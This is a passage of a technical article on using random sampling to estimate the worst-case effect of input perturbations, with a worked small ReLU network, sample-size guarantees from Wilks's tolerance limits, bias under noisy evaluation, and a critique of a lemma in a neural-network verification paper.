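# Random sampling as an estimate of the worst-case effect of a perturbation

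## What is estimated, how it is done, and which way the error goes

Random sampling is a simple way to estimate the worst-case effect of a perturbation, which is a change to a system's input or to one of its other parameters. A tester draws perturbations at random from a permitted range, runs the system with each, and reports the largest change in output. The system can be anything the tester can run, such as a neural network, a controller or a simulation. Optimisation researchers call this procedure pure random search or blind random search. *Random Search Under Additive Noise* (Devroye and Krzyzak, 2002) cites a 1958 paper by Brooks for the method's basic properties, and *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (Zhou and Spall, 2026) mentions the design of robust controllers and the tuning of machine-learning settings among its uses. This literature usually looks for a minimum, which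 is equivalent to looking for a maximum with the sign of the function reversed.

### Definitions and procedure

The perturbation region is the set of changes that the test permits, for instance every change that moves each input by at most 2. The deviation is a number that says how far the output moves under one perturbation. For a system f with a single output, an undisturbed input x₀ and a perturbation δ, a natural choice is

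d(δ) = |f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀)|.

The true maximum, M, is the largest deviation anywhere in the region. It is fixed but usually unknown. The sample maximum, M_N, is the largest deviation among N randomly drawn perturbations, so a second run will normally give a different value. The gap, M − M_N, is the amount by which the sample maximum falls short of the true maximum.

The procedure runs as follows.

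1. Fix the region and the deviation, and compute the undisturbed output f(x₀).
2. Draw a perturbation δ from the region, independently of all earlier draws. In the basic version the draw is uniform, so that the chance of landing in any part of the region equals that part's share of the volume.
3. Run the system on x₀ + δ and compute the deviation.
4. If the deviation is larger than the largest so far, keep it, together with the δ that produced it.
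5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been N draws, then report the largest deviation and N.

Papers sometimes define a measure as M but compute M_N. One example is max-sensitivity, a score for attribution methods, which explain a model's output by assigning each part of the input a share in it. The score measures how far such an explanation can shift under a small change to the input. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) and *NoiseGrad* (2021) both take the measure from Yeh and colleagues (2019) and give a formula with a maximum over the whole region. The first then approximates that maximum with 50 samples and a radius of 0.1, and the second uses 10 uniform draws and a radius of 0.2. The reported scores are therefore values of M_50 and M_10, though a reader who looks only at the formula could easily take them for M.

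### A network small enough to check by hand

For most systems of interest nobody knows M, which makes it hard to see how well a sample maximum does. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate their own method, PT-LiRPA, on a network so small that its exact output range is available. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, one output, and no bias terms. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Written out, the network is

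h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, −3x₁ + 4x₂)

g₁ = max(0, 4h₁ − 2h₂), g₂ = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂)

f(x) = −2g₁ + g₂.

At the undisturbed input (0, 1), h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 4, so g₁ = max(0, −4) = 0 and g₂ = 6, and the output is 6. Each input can change by at most 2, so the perturbation region is the square [−2, 2] × [−1, 3], which has area 16.

The lowest output in the square is −33, at the point (2, 1.5). The unit h₂ is off on and below the line x₂ = 0.75x₁. Just below that line, on the right-hand side of the square, the output is −12x₁ − 6x₂, which falls as x₂ rises. Just above the line, the output is −27x₁ + 14x₂, which rises with x₂. The lowest values therefore lie on the line, where the output is −16.5x₁, and the output is lowest where the line leaves the square, at (2, 1.5). The highest output is 132/7, or about 18.86, at (6/7, 3). The output can rise by less than 13 and fall by 39, so M = 39.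 Marzari and colleagues computed the range with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, and give it as −33 to 18.89; the small difference at the upper end does not affect M.

Now suppose that a random number generator has produced the three points in the table.

| Disturbed input | h₁, h₂ | g₁, g₂ | Output | Deviation | Sample maximum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 0.4) | 0, 5.2 | 0, 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
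| (1.6, 0.4) | 3.6, 0 | 14.4, 7.2 | −21.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| (0.5, 2.0) | 3.0, 6.5 | 0, 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 27.6 |

After three draws the sample maximum is 27.6 and the gap is 11.4. The third draw added nothing.

### Why the sample maximum never overshoots

Every deviation used to compute M_N comes from a point in the region, and M is at least as large as the deviation at every point there. So M_N ≤ M for any system, region or number of draws. The argument requires exact evaluations, since noise can make a sampled deviation look larger than it is. Marzari and colleagues state the same inequality for single units inside a network, where the lowest and highest sampled values always lie within the unit's true range. Control engineers use a version for sets. In *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020), the sampled states are certain to lie inside the reachable set, which contains every state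 that a system can reach.

In a region like the square above, M_N will in practice be smaller than M, because only the point (2, 1.5) reaches 39 and a uniform draw has no chance of hitting one exact point.

A sample maximum can prove that a system is fragile, but it cannot on its own prove that the system is robust. If a specification allows the output of the example network to move by at most 25, the second draw proves that the network fails, and the tester can show the input that makes it fail. If the specification allows 30, none of the three draws finds a violation, even though the network's worst case exceeds the limit by 9.

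Averaging the sample maxima from ten runs still gives an estimate that is too low, because the errors all fall on the same side of the truth and cannot cancel. It is better to take the largest of the ten, which is equivalent to a single run with ten times as many draws.

### The probability of a given gap

The likely size of the gap depends on how much of the region comes close to the worst case. The exceedance fraction, p(t), measures this as the share of the region's volume where the deviation d(δ) is within t of the true maximum M, so that d(δ) ≥ M − t.

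The gap is larger than t exactly when every draw has missed that part of the region. A single uniform draw misses it with probability 1 − p(t). The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and

P(gap > t) = (1 − p(t))^N.

The formula appears under various names in analyses of random search. Zhou and Spall use it for the smallest loss among a run of candidate points, and Marzari and colleagues use it as a step in a proof. It also holds for non-uniform draws if p(t) is the probability that one draw lands in the near-worst part, rather than that part's share of the volume.

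In the example network, for t = 3.9 (a tenth of the true maximum), the inputs whose deviation is at least 35.1 form a thin triangle against the right-hand edge of the square, with corners at about (2, 0.85), (2, 1.78) and (1.76, 1.32). The triangle's area is about 0.11 and the square's is 16, so p(3.9) is roughly 0.7%. Three draws all miss the triangle 98% of the time, a hundred draws about half the time, and a thousand draws about once in a thousand runs.

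The same formula gives the average gap. The mean of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral, over t, of the probability that it exceeds t, so

E[gap] = ∫₀^M (1 − p(t))^N dt.

*Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) uses this integral as the starting point for a bound on the rate at which random search converges. It also shows what one more draw is worth. Going from N to N + 1 draws raises the expected sample maximum by

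∫₀^M p(t)(1 − p(t))^N dt,

which is never negative and shrinks as N grows, because each further draw multiplies the integrand by another factor of at most one. A symmetry argument points the same way. Among N + 1 independent draws each is as likely as any other to be the largest, so the last one sets a new record with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). After a hundred draws, the next has at most one chance in 101 of changing the reported figure at all. A long stretch without a new record is therefore what a tester should expect to see, whether or not the sample maximum is anywhere near M.

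### When it converges, and when it never does

If the deviation is continuous and the region is a box or a ball, including its boundary, then some point of the region attains M, and nearby points have deviations close to M. However small t is, those nearby points take up some volume, so p(t) is greater than zero and (1 − p(t))^N goes to zero as N grows. Since M_N never decreases with N, it converges to M with probability one. The argument needs less than continuity everywhere. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) assumes continuity only near the optimum, along with error-free evaluations. The rate of convergence depends on how p(t) behaves for small t.

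Without continuity, the result can fail. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, give a counterexample for minimization in which f(x) = x² everywhere except at x = 1, where f(1) = −10. The true minimum is −10, but a random search converges to 0 because its draws have zero probability of landing exactly on x = 1.

The same problem arises in the example network if its output is changed only at the input (1, 1), so that the deviation there is 1,000. The true maximum is then 1,000, but M_N still approaches 39. In the formula, p(t) is zero for every t below 961, so the probability of a gap larger than 900, for example, is 1 for every N.

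In such cases, the largest deviation found by random draws approaches the essential maximum instead, which is the lowest level that the deviation exceeds only on a set of zero volume. For minimization, Solis and Wets prove convergence to the corresponding essential minimum under very weak assumptions, and Devroye and Krzyzak describe it as the smallest value that random search can be expected to reach.

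A ReLU network with finite weights is continuous, so it cannot contain a spike of zero width, but it can contain one so narrow that any realistic number of draws will probably miss it. If a spike takes up one millionth of the region, a thousand draws miss it with a probability of 99.9%. Solis and Wets report a related remark by Dixon about the search for a stopping rule. At every stage some patch of the region remains unsampled, and one can smoothly redefine the function there so that the patch contains the true optimum, without changing any sampled value. So no finite list of sampled deviations can show that the gap is small unless the tester also knows something about the function between the samples. *Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2014) defines a true worst case and its sampled estimate side by side, and also warns that in general nothing guarantees that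 the two are close.

### Other methods, and why people sample anyway

A tester can also estimate M by evaluating the deviation on a grid of regularly spaced points. With eleven values per input, the grid requires 121 evaluations for two inputs but about 26 billion for ten, and the largest deviation found on it can still be less than M.

Gradient search starts at a point in the region and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the deviation. From the second draw in the table, it moves to the right-hand edge of the square and then up that edge, reaching a deviation of 39. From the first draw, it moves into a flat area where both units of the first layer are off and gets stuck at a deviation of 6.

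A certified upper bound approaches M from above. It is a value that has been proved to be at least as large as any deviation in the region. Marzari and colleagues report two such calculations for the example network. Interval bound propagation, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the layers, confines the output to [−56, 32], so the deviation is at most 62. CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines, confines the output to [−42, 24.3] and lowers the bound to 48. Finding M exactly is harder because the underlying problem is in general NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow.

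Sampling remains popular mainly because it asks for so little. It needs no gradients and no access to the inside of the system, and Zhou and Spall point out that with uniform draws it has no coefficients to tune. The draws do not depend on one another, so a tester can spread them over as many machines as are available. For the example network the whole procedure, network included, fits in a few lines of Python:

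```
from random import uniform

def f(x, y):
    a, b = max(0, 2*x + y), max(0, -3*x + 4*y)
    return -2*max(0, 4*a - 2*b) + max(0, 2*a + b)

best = 0
for _ in range(1000):
    best = max(best, abs(f(uniform(-2, 2), uniform(-1, 3)) - 6))
```

Zhou and Spall say that random search may need a very large number of evaluations, especially in high dimensions. Devroye and Krzyzak, drawing on work by Jarvis from 1975, judge it nearly the best method for the most difficult functions, those with jumps, many separate peaks and many dimensions. They judge it possibly the worst method for smooth functions with a single peak.

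## Choosing the region, the deviation and the way of drawing

Before the first draw, a tester must decide which perturbations the region contains, how to measure the deviation and how to draw. For a given measure of deviation, M depends only on the region, while p(t) also depends on how the tester draws. An instruction to "draw uniformly" is ambiguous, because a draw can be uniform by volume, by surface area or in the parameters of some transformation.

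### Setting up the region

Both inputs of the example network have the same scale, so a limit of 2 works for both, but real inputs often differ in scale and kind. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) test networks on clinical records, among other data. They scale the noise on each numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation, round the result where the feature is discrete, and leave categories such as gender unchanged, because changing them would alter the meaning of the record. Their noise is Gaussian and therefore unbounded, whereas a worst-case estimate needs a bounded region. They report a level that the error stays below with 95% probability, not the maximum error.

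The shape of the region also affects M. In a cube, every input can reach its limit at once, while in a ball, a large change to one input limits how much the others can change. If a system adds up three inputs, and the undisturbed inputs are all zero, M is 3 in a cube that allows each input to change by 1, but √3, or about 1.73, in a ball of radius 1. In the example network, replacing the square with the disc of radius 2 inside it lowers M only slightly, from 39 to about 38.1.

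Constraints between inputs can matter more. Suppose the two inputs of the example network can never add up to more than 1. This rules out half of the square, including the worst point, so M falls to 24, at the corner (2, −1). A tester who ignored the constraint would report failures that could never occur.

### One maximum, several ways of drawing

If a system has three inputs, its output equals the first input and the undisturbed input is zero, then M is 1 for the surface of the unit ball, the whole ball and the surrounding cube. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives the exact distribution of a single coordinate for uniform draws from the surface and from the ball. The table applies those formulas to three dimensions and adds two other ways of drawing.

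| Way of drawing | Share of draws within 0.1 of M | Chance that 100 draws all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the surface of the ball | 10% | 0.003% |
| Uniform in the ball | 1.45% | 23% |
| In the ball, with the radius drawn uniformly | 0.52% | 60% |
| Uniform in the cube | 10% | 0.003% |

Surface draws do well both here and in the example network because the worst perturbations lie on the surface. In the example network, draws spread evenly along the edge of the square land within 3.9 of M 5.8% of the time, against 0.7% for draws from the whole square. The network has no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles the output, and its extreme outputs must lie on the edge. A network with bias terms can have its worst case in the interior, which surface draws never reach. M is then smaller for the surface than for the ball.

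Transformation parameters, such as rotation angles, translations and zoom factors, raise a similar problem. Suppose a test can rescale an image by any factor between 0.5 and 2. If the factor itself is uniform, a third of the draws shrink the image. If the logarithm of the factor is uniform, half of them do. The region and M are the same in both cases, but p(t) is not. If the worst factors were those from 0.5 to 0.55, 3.3% of the draws would fall in that range with a uniform factor and 6.9% with a uniform logarithm. A report should therefore specify which parameter was uniform.

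### Correct samplers

For a cube or a box, it is enough to draw each coordinate independently and uniformly between its limits.

To sample uniformly from the surface of a ball in d dimensions, the tester draws d independent standard Gaussian numbers and divides the resulting vector by its length. The points are uniform because the Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) contrasts this method with a faulty shortcut that draws points from a cube and projects them all onto the sphere. The cube extends further towards its corners than towards its faces, so too many of the projected points lie in the corner directions. Discarding the points outside the ball before projecting removes the fault.

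For the inside of a ball, the direction is the same but the radius needs care. The part of a unit ball within radius r has a share r^d of the volume, so the radius must have the density d·r^(d−1). *Circumspheres of sets of n+1 random points* (2018) obtains this by multiplying the random direction by u^(1/d), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. In Python:

```
from random import gauss, random
from math import sqrt

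def ball_point(d, radius):
    z = [gauss(0, 1) for _ in range(d)]
    length = sqrt(sum(v*v for v in z))
    r = radius * random() ** (1/d)
    return [r * v / length for v in z]
```

A common mistake is to use u itself as the radius. Weisstein shows in *Disk Point Picking* that this concentrates points near the centre of a disc, and that the correct radius is the square root of u. Using u puts half of the draws in the inner half of the radius, which holds only a quarter of the disc's area. The error grows with the dimension d. Close to the surface, a uniform radius produces only 1/d as many draws as the correct method, so in 50 dimensions a tester would need about 50 times as many draws for the same chance of hitting a small patch there. The sample maximum will therefore tend to be lower than the number of draws suggests.

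When the region has an awkward shape, the tester can use rejection: draw uniformly from a simpler region that contains it and discard the points that fall outside. The accepted draws are then uniform over the original region. Chen and Zhou (1999) show in *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* that collecting N accepted draws takes N/ρ attempts on average, where ρ is the fraction of the simpler region that the original region fills. In the example network with the constraint on the sum of the inputs, ρ is one half, so 1,000 accepted draws take about 2,000 attempts. Chen and Zhou recommend fixing the number of accepted draws in advance. If the tester fixes the number of attempts instead, any guarantee depends on ρ, which is usually unknown and slow to estimate.

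Rejection becomes useless when ρ is tiny. A disc fills 79% of the square around it, but a ball fills only 0.25% of the cube around it in ten dimensions and about 10⁻²⁸ of it in 50. *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) gives the exact share for every ℓp ball (the set where the p-th powers of the absolute coordinates add up to at most 1) and a sampler that rejects no finished points. The sampler draws each coordinate Yᵢ with density proportional to exp(−|t|^p), adds an independent, exponentially distributed number Z to the sum of the |Yᵢ|^p, and divides the vector by the p-th root of the total.

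### Volume near the surface

In high dimensions, almost all points drawn uniformly from a ball lie near its surface. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems*, call this the surface effect. In d dimensions, the share of a ball's volume that lies beyond a radius s is 1 − (s/r)^d, where r is the ball's radius. When the unknown is a 5 × 5 matrix of complex numbers, d is 50, and 99.5% of the volume lies beyond 0.9r.

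Chen and colleagues object that uniform sampling exaggerates everyday risk. Engineers try to keep modelling errors small, so large errors should be rarer than small ones, yet uniform sampling tests almost only large ones. They describe a 50-dimensional ball cut into 20 layers of equal thickness, where the system fails in the 11th layer and the two outermost. By their formulas, uniform sampling gives a probability of acceptable performance of about 0.5%, although 17 of the 20 layers are good. They propose drawing the radius uniformly instead, which raises the figure to 85%.

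This objection is sound for a probability of failure but has little force against a worst case, because M stays the same however unlikely the perturbation that causes it. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, note that classical robustness analysis starts from bounds on the parameters and assumes no distribution. In one of their examples, a system with twelve uncertain coefficients is certain to be stable as long as each coefficient stays within 0.021 of its nominal value. They widened the limit to 0.03 and drew 100,000 uniform samples, of which 99.951% were stable. An engineer might accept that risk, but the worst case in the wider region is still instability. A test with a thousand draws would find no unstable case about 61% of the time.

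Barmish and Lagoa proved in *The uniform distribution* (1997) that, under certain conditions, the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of acceptable performance of any distribution in which the parameters are independent, symmetric around zero and no more likely to be large than small. One condition is that the set of acceptable values is convex and symmetric. Without such conditions, uniform sampling can understate the risk. In a circuit with two uncertain capacitors, Lagoa and Barmish found that uniform draws met the specification 69% of the time over the full ranges but 49% of the time over narrower ranges around the centre.

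If the system failed only in the 11th layer of the layered ball, a uniform draw would hit that layer about once in ten trillion attempts, whereas a draw with a uniform radius would hit it once in 20. A tester who does not know where the worst case lies can split the draws evenly between the two methods. For any t, the share of draws that come within t of M is then at least half that of the better method. If very large perturbations are not credible, the right correction is to make the region smaller.

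### Choosing the deviation

The deviation can be continuous, such as a distance or a loss, or a yes/no value for whether the system failed. Lagoa and Barmish's framework allows both, with a system's gain or overshoot as continuous examples and stability as a yes/no one.

Measuring the deviation as a flip discards the size of each movement. Suppose the specification allows the example network's output to move by at most 30. The three draws in the first section had deviations of 0.8, 27.6 and 6.5, so a yes/no test would record three passes, as it would for a network whose output never moved. The continuous deviation shows that one draw used 92% of the allowance. Among draws that fail, a flip gives a deviation of 30.1 the same score as one of 39. It also provides no slope for gradient search to follow and no upper tail from which to judge how much larger the deviation might get.

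For a classifier, a natural continuous choice is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The label flips when the margin falls below zero, so a tester who records the margin can still count the flips afterwards. For classification, Levene and Harris use the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, rescaled so that a completely wrong prediction scores 1.

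The tester must also decide what to compare the disturbed output with. Levene and Harris define one error against the correct answer and another against the network's own undisturbed output. A perturbation that happens to correct a mistake reduces the first error but makes the second large. Both measures average over a whole data set, which suits a study of typical performance but can hide a very large deviation on one input.

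### When each evaluation is noisy

A sample maximum is certain not to exceed the true worst case only if the evaluations are exact. A stochastic simulator gives a different result on each run, and a language model that picks its words at random can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation in a model's answers prediction noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, led to the same safety verdict as five runs with different random seeds. Agreement was 98.7% when the model always chose the likeliest next word, and 90.3% at temperature 1, where the choice is more random.

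The largest of many noisy readings tends to be one in which the noise was high. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use Jensen's inequality in *Valuing Winners* to show that the largest reading is, on average, at least as large as the largest true value. If every perturbation has the same true deviation and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average excess grows from about 1.5σ for 10 readings to 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. A system with a true deviation of 10 everywhere and noise of σ = 2 would show a sample maximum of about 16.5 after 1,000 draws.

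The bias is smaller when the true deviations differ widely, because the perturbation with the largest reading is then more likely to have a large true deviation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) puts the average overstatement at (1 − h²)sκ, where s is the standard deviation of the readings, κ is the average maximum of as many standard Gaussian draws as there are candidates, and h² is the share of the readings' variance that comes from true differences. It also shows that even a single candidate's reading can be biased if the tester reports it only when it passes a threshold. For example, if a perturbation's true deviation is one σ below a robustness limit, its reading will sometimes exceed the limit, and the readings that do are on average 1.53σ too high.

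Noise and incomplete sampling push the result in opposite directions, and the reported figure doesn't show which error is larger. The remedy is to rerun the system with fresh randomness on the perturbation that gave the largest deviation, and to discard the original reading. The average of the new readings is an unbiased estimate of the true deviation at that point, which cannot exceed M. With 100 new runs, its standard error is σ/10. The undisturbed output also needs repeated runs, because an error in it affects every measured deviation.

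In simulations of language model evaluation, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing the best candidate and reporting its score on the same data inflated the score by 1.5 percentage points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. Scoring on separate data kept the bias within 0.4 points. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) put the possible inflation from choosing the best of 10 to about 30 single-run readings at 0.05 to 0.06, more than its threshold of 0.035, and measured the affected results again before reporting them. Averaging four runs per reading would have halved this bound but required four times as many runs for every candidate, so repeating only the winner usually takes fewer runs.

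When measurements are noisy, the perturbation with the largest measured effect may not be the worst in the sample. A tester can guard against this by re-measuring the top twenty, say. Picking the largest of the new readings brings back some of the bias, though, so the final choice needs another set of runs. Cross-fitting instead picks the perturbation with the largest measured effect on one half of the data, estimates its effect on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting removed bias best when the true values were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart.

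None of this applies if the question is whether the system can ever produce a certain output. The random seed is then part of the perturbation, and the region contains every pair of input change and seed. Each evaluation is exact for its pair, so a single harmful answer proves that the system can give one, even if a second run on the same input with a different seed is harmless.

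## Choosing the number of draws: what N samples guarantee

After choosing the region and the sampling method, the tester must choose the number of draws, N. The chance that the sample maximum M_N comes within a given distance of M depends on p(t), which the tester usually does not know. A weaker guarantee, which requires no knowledge of the system, limits the share of the region where the deviation is larger than M_N.

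### The coverage guarantee

The guarantee has two parts. Coverage is the share of the region where the deviation does not exceed the sample maximum. Confidence is the probability, over repeated sampling, that the coverage is at least as large as claimed.

Suppose the tester wants a coverage of at least 1 − ε. Take the worst part of the region, made up of the perturbations with the largest deviations, and make it just large enough to fill a share ε of the volume. If even one draw lands there, every perturbation with a deviation above M_N also lies in that worst part, so such perturbations fill at most ε of the region. The claim can fail only if all N draws miss the worst part. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − ε, so the probability of failure is (1 − ε)^N. To keep this at or below δ, the tester needs

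N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

The confidence is then at least 1 − δ. The table gives the smallest N for some common choices.

| Coverage | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of draws by about 2.3, while raising coverage from 95% to 99.9% multiplies it by about 51. At 95% confidence, a coverage of 1 − ε requires about 3/ε draws.

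The derivation assumes that the deviation exceeds some level on exactly a share ε of the region. This can fail if the deviation is constant over part of the region. In the example network, the deviation is exactly 6 on 5.7% of the square. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008) proves that the guarantee holds without the assumption. Ties never make the true confidence lower than the formula gives, and they make it higher only if they occur at the level that separates the worst ε from the rest. The tied value of 6 in the example network is far below that level, so the table's figures are exact for this network at these coverages.

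The guarantee also applies when each draw either passes or fails. If 59 draws all pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the region fails.

Coverage with a stated confidence is different from average coverage. N draws, sorted by deviation, divide the region into N + 1 blocks: one below the smallest deviation drawn, one between each pair of neighbours, and one above the largest. If the deviation is continuous, each block has an average volume of 1/(N + 1). The draws cover every block except the one above the largest deviation, so the average coverage is N/(N + 1). Nineteen draws therefore cover 95% of the region on average, but they cover at least 95% in only 62% of runs. Proschan (1952) separates the two claims for intervals that should contain a given proportion of a population. If a report gives a coverage without a confidence, the reader can't tell which kind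 of coverage it is.

### What the percentages refer to

The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. Fifty-nine draws give the same coverage for a network with two inputs as for one with 150,000. This is because the argument uses only how the deviations rank by size, and each perturbation has one deviation, however many inputs it changes.

For the same reason, the guarantee limits the volume that the exceptions occupy, but not how large their deviations can be. If the example network had a deviation of 1,000 over 1% of the square, 59 draws would miss that part 55% of the time. The largest deviation found would then be at most 39, yet the claim of 95% coverage would still be correct in most of those runs. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their use of the guarantee and add separate bounds on the size of the error, based on extreme value theory, the statistics of largest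 and smallest values.

For the example network as it stands, we know the exact deviation everywhere, so we can convert coverage into deviation. The worst 5% of the square is a triangle against the right-hand edge, and the smallest deviation in it is about 28.5. With 95% confidence, 59 draws therefore give a sample maximum of at least 28.5, while the true maximum is 39. If the specification allows a deviation of 30, a run can meet the 95%/95% guarantee and still find no violation. The guaranteed value rises to 34.3 with 459 draws at 99%/99%, and to 37.5 with 6,905 draws at 99.9%/99.9%. Calculating these values requires knowing how the deviation is distributed over the region, and a tester who knew that would not need to sample.

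What the percentages mean also depends on how the points are drawn. If the 59 draws are spread evenly along the edge of the square, the guarantee covers 95% of the edge, and the sample maximum is at least 35.6 with the same confidence. Both results would be reported as 95%/95%, though one is much closer to M. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu ask which distribution makes such a probability reasonable and use two worst-case criteria to support the uniform one. Choosing the uniform distribution makes the percentages easier to interpret but does not bring M_N closer to M.

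Constraints also affect what the percentage should be measured against. In their 1999 paper on constrained problems, Chen and Zhou measure coverage as a share of the permitted perturbations, and argue that this is a better indicator than absolute volume. If the constraints left only 4% of a square, it could be true that at most 5% of the square exceeds the sample maximum even if every permitted perturbation exceeded it. When draws that violate the constraints are rejected, N therefore counts only the accepted draws.

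### From factory parts to control systems and reactors

The idea comes from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. The statistician Samuel Wilks answered with tolerance limits, which are computed from a sample and contain a stated proportion of the population with a stated confidence. He set out the method in a 1941 paper on sample sizes and in *Statistical Prediction with Special Reference to the Problem of Tolerance Limits* (1942). The limits are distribution-free, meaning they hold whatever the shape of the population. In a sampled robustness test, the population consists of the deviations of all perturbations in the region, and the sample maximum is an upper tolerance limit.

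Control engineers arrived at the same formula in the 1990s. They wanted to know how badly a controller could perform when the controlled system's parameters were uncertain, and many exact versions of that problem are NP-hard. In *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997) derived explicit bounds on the number of samples needed for an accuracy and confidence fixed in advance. Chen and Zhou credit the bound to them and, independently, to Khargonekar and Tikku.

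Tempo and his co-authors stress that the number of draws they require is much smaller than in the classical results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for estimating a proportion, requires 26,492 draws to estimate the share of failures to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, whereas 459 draws are enough for the sample maximum to cover 99% of the region with the same confidence. The first number grows with 1/ε² and the second only with 1/ε, because bounding one end of the distribution is easier than estimating a proportion. The sample maximum does not measure the share of failures at any other level.

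Existing probabilistic methods in control theory define robustness by the volume of destabilising perturbations, or equivalently by the probability of a violation, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (Renganathan, 2025). Renganathan's own method instead uses a distance between the nominal and the disturbed system.

The best-established engineering use is in nuclear safety. Analysts simulate an accident, such as a large break in a reactor's cooling pipes, with computer codes that have dozens of uncertain inputs. One criterion for such an accident is that the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel must stay below 1,200 °C with at least 95% probability, at a confidence level of at least 95%. An analyst can draw the uncertain inputs at random 59 times, run the code for each set and compare the highest temperature with the limit.

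Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in the Idaho National Laboratory paper *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the 95/95 formula as a common approach in the nuclear industry that needs as few as 59 code runs. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, full Monte Carlo simulation has, at least historically, required too many runs of these complex codes to be practical. The paper names Westinghouse's ASTRUM as a method that relies on Wilks's theorem.

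Hallee and Metzroth warn that the result tends to overpredict the 95th percentile substantially and can be overly conservative. The sample maximum can do this even though it never exceeds the true maximum M. The reactor criterion concerns the 95th percentile, and the highest of 59 results lies above that percentile in 95% of such samples. In the example network, the 95th percentile of the deviation is 28.5 and the true maximum is 39, so a sample maximum of 34 would overestimate the percentile and underestimate the maximum. An engineer who uses the 59-run rule for a worst-case claim therefore loses the safety margin that makes it conservative in reactor analysis.

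### Bounding the minimum and the maximum together

Some tests report the range of the output, from the smallest value seen to the largest, and not a single deviation. Fifty-nine draws are then too few for 95%/95%. The range leaves out two of the N + 1 blocks, one at each end. Since all blocks behave alike, the two have the same combined volume, on average and in distribution, as the top two blocks. The top two together exceed ε exactly when at most one draw lands in the highest ε of the region. For a continuous output, the probability of failure is therefore

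(1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1).

With 59 draws and ε = 5%, this is about 20%, so the confidence is about 80%. Reaching 95% confidence takes 93 draws. For 99% confidence with ε = 1%, it takes 662 draws instead of 459. Chen and Zhou derive an equivalent condition and give 9,230 draws for 99.9% confidence with ε = 0.1%.

*Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) covers the general case, in which a tolerance region leaves out any number of blocks, m. A single upper limit has m = 1, and a range from the minimum to the maximum has m = 2. Kirkpatrick's 1977 tables use the same count.

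A tester needs more draws to bound several outputs at once, because the sample maximum for each output can leave out a different part of the distribution. Covering at least 95% of the distribution with 95% confidence takes 93 draws for two outputs and 124 for three. The patent *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits* traces this extension of Wilks's method to Wald in 1943 and to a reformulation by Guba, Makai and Pal in 2003.

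A tester who only needs to know how far a single output moves can report M_N alone and avoid the extra draws. M_N measures movement in either direction, so 59 draws suffice. The interval f(x₀) ± M_N is usually wider than the sampled range because it extends equally far above and below f(x₀).

Marzari and colleagues appear to have missed the distinction between one limit and two in PT-LiRPA. Their method draws random inputs, records the smallest and largest values that reach each unit of the network, and uses this range to tighten a verifier's bounds. Lemma 3.1 states that, after n draws, the range is correct for at least a share R of the region with a confidence of at least 1 − R^n. This formula applies to a single limit, but the range has both a lower and an upper limit.

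The case n = 1 shows that the lemma is wrong as stated. With one draw, the smallest and largest values are the same, so the range is a single point. If the unit's value varies continuously, that point covers none of the region, yet the lemma gives 50% confidence that it covers half. The correct confidence is 1 − R^n − n(1 − R)R^(n−1), which is zero for n = 1.

The lemma's error has a limited effect when the sample is large. For the example network, Marzari and colleagues take 10,000 draws and claim 99% confidence that the ranges of all the units hold simultaneously on 99.9% of the square. Their formula for several units requires about 23,900 draws per unit, even counting only the four hidden ones, and the corrected version requires about 32,800. However, 10,000 draws per unit are enough for a slightly weaker guarantee of more than 99% confidence that all four ranges hold simultaneously on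 at least 99.6% of the square. The error matters more for small samples. With 59 draws, the lemma gives 95% confidence, but the correct figure is 80%. The bounds based on extreme value theory do not depend on the lemma.

### Many inputs, early stopping and repeated attempts

The guarantee applies to one undisturbed input, one system and one planned run. Testers often apply it to more than that.

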